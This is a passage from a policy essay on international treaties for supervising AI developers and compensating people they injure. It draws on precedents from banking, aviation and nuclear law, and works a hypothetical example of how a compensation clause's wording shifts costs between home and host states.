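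A host state may know about a danger and still lack the power to stop it. Supervisors from several countries formed a college for BCCI in the late 1980s, but the bank stayed open until July 1991. Such colleges also do not settle who pays. In September 2008 Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, whose supervisors had worked together for years, agreed to jointly put €11.2 billion into the bank Fortis. Within a week, the Dutch government had instead bought the bank's Dutch business for €16.8 billion.

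A seat on a joint supervisory body can weaken a host state's later claim for compensation, because the home state could reply that the host state's officials had read the same test results and raised no objection. The treaty should therefore let any member record a written objection and require the home supervisor to answer it within a fixed time.

### Recognition only after review

Under the EEA's banking passport, host states must accept every other member's supervision. Host states could instead accept another country's supervision only after examining it. The United States adopted this rule for banks in December 1991, five months after BCCI closed. A foreign bank that wanted to open an American branch had to show that its home authorities supervised its worldwide business. American aviation officials similarly check whether a country's regulator meets international safety standards, and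 can restrict all of that country's airlines if it does not.

For AI, reviewers would examine the home state's laws, its staff and how it had used its powers. If it passed, host states would accept its inspections of the developer rather than repeat them. If it failed, they could inspect the developer themselves or bar the company from their markets.

One successful review could spare a capable small state separate inspections by 50 governments and give it a clear list of things to fix. The FATF put Malta on its "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring in June 2021, and Malta made enough changes to be removed a year later. Malta still resists foreign gambling judgments after years of legal argument, so the threat to its reputation as a financial centre seems to have worked faster than a lawsuit.

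The small state risks losing a larger state's recognition for unrelated reasons. The EU had recognised Switzerland's stock exchanges as equivalent to its own, but let this lapse in mid-2019 during a dispute over a much wider agreement. Nobody had found that Swiss supervision of the exchanges had deteriorated. A treaty should therefore list the grounds for withdrawal, require a warning period and let the home state appeal to neutral reviewers.

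The main advantage for a host state is that it keeps the right to refuse. The weakness is that a regulator that passes a review may become more lenient later. Reviewers should come back often and look at how the regulator treated the developer, including any requests it refused.

A host state with a small market has little leverage on its own, so it needs a joint review whose result applies in many markets. Even then, large home states would probably face less pressure than small ones. The FATF found serious gaps in American rules on company ownership in 2016, but it has never put the United States on its grey list. Few host states would refuse American AI even if American supervision failed a review.

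### One supranational supervisor

A treaty could also create one supervisor for many countries, as the euro area did for its largest banks with the European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU did for AI models with the Commission's AI Office. This supervisor could inspect a developer and withdraw its models in every member country.

With a joint supervisor, a small home state would no longer have to find 100 specialists among 400,000 residents, and nobody could accuse it of protecting its largest taxpayer. It might also gain influence over other countries' developers. The Maltese and German supervisors each have one vote on the board that prepares the ECB's supervisory decisions. Countries outside the euro can also join the system, as Bulgaria and Croatia did in 2020, but they get no seat on the ECB's governing council, which formally adopts the decisions. A treaty that admitted outsiders on those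 terms would leave them in the same position as Iceland, which has no vote on the EU's privacy board.

The home state's strongest objection is that it could lose the power to supervise developers but still have to pay for the harm they cause. Latvia was in a similar position with the bank ABLV. In February 2018 the US Treasury proposed cutting ABLV off from the American financial system because of money laundering, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The European Central Bank (ECB) then declared that the bank was failing. Latvia's national scheme was responsible for covering the guaranteed deposits, although the ECB supervised the bank. If a treaty moves the supervision of AI developers to a common body, a small home state should insist that most of the duty to pay moves with it.

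Host states would get a supervisor with no national company to favour, and possibly a vote. But it would protect only the countries that joined, and if the United States stayed out, the supervisor would have no right to enter OpenAI's or Anthropic's laboratories. Trager and colleagues also doubt that strong states would accept central inspection, noting that under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, inspectors check declarations only from countries without nuclear weapons. They add that referring violations to the UN Security Council is slow and highly political.

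Negotiators can combine these designs. Recognition after review could begin among a few willing states, with a joint committee for each developer, and reviewers could credit a small state for help from a foreign safety institute. A supranational supervisor would take much longer to set up. Euro-area governments created theirs only after a severe crisis, even though they already shared a currency, a court and a body of law.

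### Two clauses that differ by a few words

None of these designs determines who pays, so the treaty needs a separate clause on compensation. Here are two possible versions. The scheme clause reads:

> Each Party shall set up a scheme to compensate persons injured by the AI models of developers established in its territory, with cover of €3 billion for each accident.

The payment clause reads:

> Each Party shall ensure that persons injured by the AI models of developers established in its territory receive the compensation due to them, up to €3 billion for each accident.

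Suppose the invented state, with its GDP of €30 billion, signs one of them and sets up a scheme. Its developer has paid in €300 million when an accident leaves a gap of €14 billion. Under the scheme clause, the victims share the €300 million. The government can argue that the treaty required only that it set up the scheme, with rules that promised €3 billion. The EFTA Court accepted a similar argument in the Icesave case. Under the payment clause, the government must pay the other €2.7 billion, which is 9% of GDP or €6,750 per resident. Neither clause covers the remaining €11 billion, which is left for an industry pool or other states to cover.

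The wording of the Council of Europe's convention falls between the two. Its parties must "adopt or maintain measures to ensure" that remedies are available. This is a duty to adopt measures, although the word "ensure" makes it sound like a promise of results. A negotiator for a host state should not accept that phrase in a clause about payment.

The payment clause also leaves room for argument. The Icesave judges did not decide whether a duty to "ensure" payment would hold in a banking crisis of any size, and a government facing a huge bill would certainly raise the point. Host states could ask for these additions:

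| What the home state might argue | Words that would answer it |
|---|---|
| The accident was too large for anyone to foresee | "whatever the size or cause of the accident" |
| Nobody has declared the developer insolvent yet | "within 90 days after the developer has failed to pay" |
| It may help its own residents first | "on equal terms, wherever the injury occurred" |
| The developer has since moved abroad | "established in its territory when it trained or released the model" |
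| The clause gives individuals no rights | "injured persons may enforce this duty in the courts of that Party" |
| No court has authority over the dispute | "any Party may bring a dispute before" a named court |

The treaty must also specify which country's law determines the "compensation due to them", or name a body to decide it. Otherwise, the home state could dispute every claim before paying anything.

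A small home state should ask for a yearly limit on what it pays as well as a limit for each accident, because two accidents in one year would otherwise double the bill. It should also have the right to take over the claims of the victims it pays and pursue the developer's remaining assets.

However carefully a treaty is worded, the home state may not have enough money to pay. Host states should therefore ask it to prove every year that it could, for example by showing a credit agreement with a bank or another government. A state that cannot find a lender before an accident is unlikely to find one afterward.

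### Charging a bad supervisor more

The treaty can also use the compensation clause to penalize a home state that neglects its duties. Suppose the home state pays the first €3 billion if it failed its latest review and the first €1.5 billion if it passed. Shared funds cover the difference when it passed, so victims receive the same amount either way.

With a fixed limit of €3 billion, supervision that cut the yearly chance of an accident from 3% to 2% would save the home state €30 million a year, as in the earlier example. With the two limits, the state's expected yearly cost would fall from €90 million to €30 million, saving it €60 million. That is about three times the cost of an authority with 100 specialists, so a government that looked only at its own budget would have a much clearer reason to fund one.

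The weakness is that host states would help finance the shared funds, so they would save money whenever a home state failed its review. Their officials should therefore not act as reviewers. The review must also be complete before any accident, because no panel could judge a regulator calmly while other governments were waiting to learn which of them owed €1.5 billion.

Making a home state pay more would not stop it if it was already ignoring a danger. Host states therefore need the right to suspend the model in their own markets at once and justify the decision afterwards. The home state can ask for a time limit on such orders, perhaps 30 days unless neutral experts confirm the danger. In return, it should accept that a suspension on its own territory may be the only one that protects people everywhere, because the developer can change or switch off the model there.

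### Having the text ready

Governments may agree to share information long before they agree to share costs. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and Sweden detected the radiation before the Soviet Union announced the accident. Five months later, states adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and it took effect that October. The agreement that connected the two treaty systems for nuclear compensation followed in 1988 and did not take effect until 1992.

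Tran thinks a sudden AI disaster could similarly create a short period in which governments see that acting alone is not enough. A host state that wants a payment clause should have a draft ready by then, with figures, and try to attach it to the agreement on incident reports. Once the reporting rules are in force and the disaster is out of the news, the home state will have little reason to discuss payment again.
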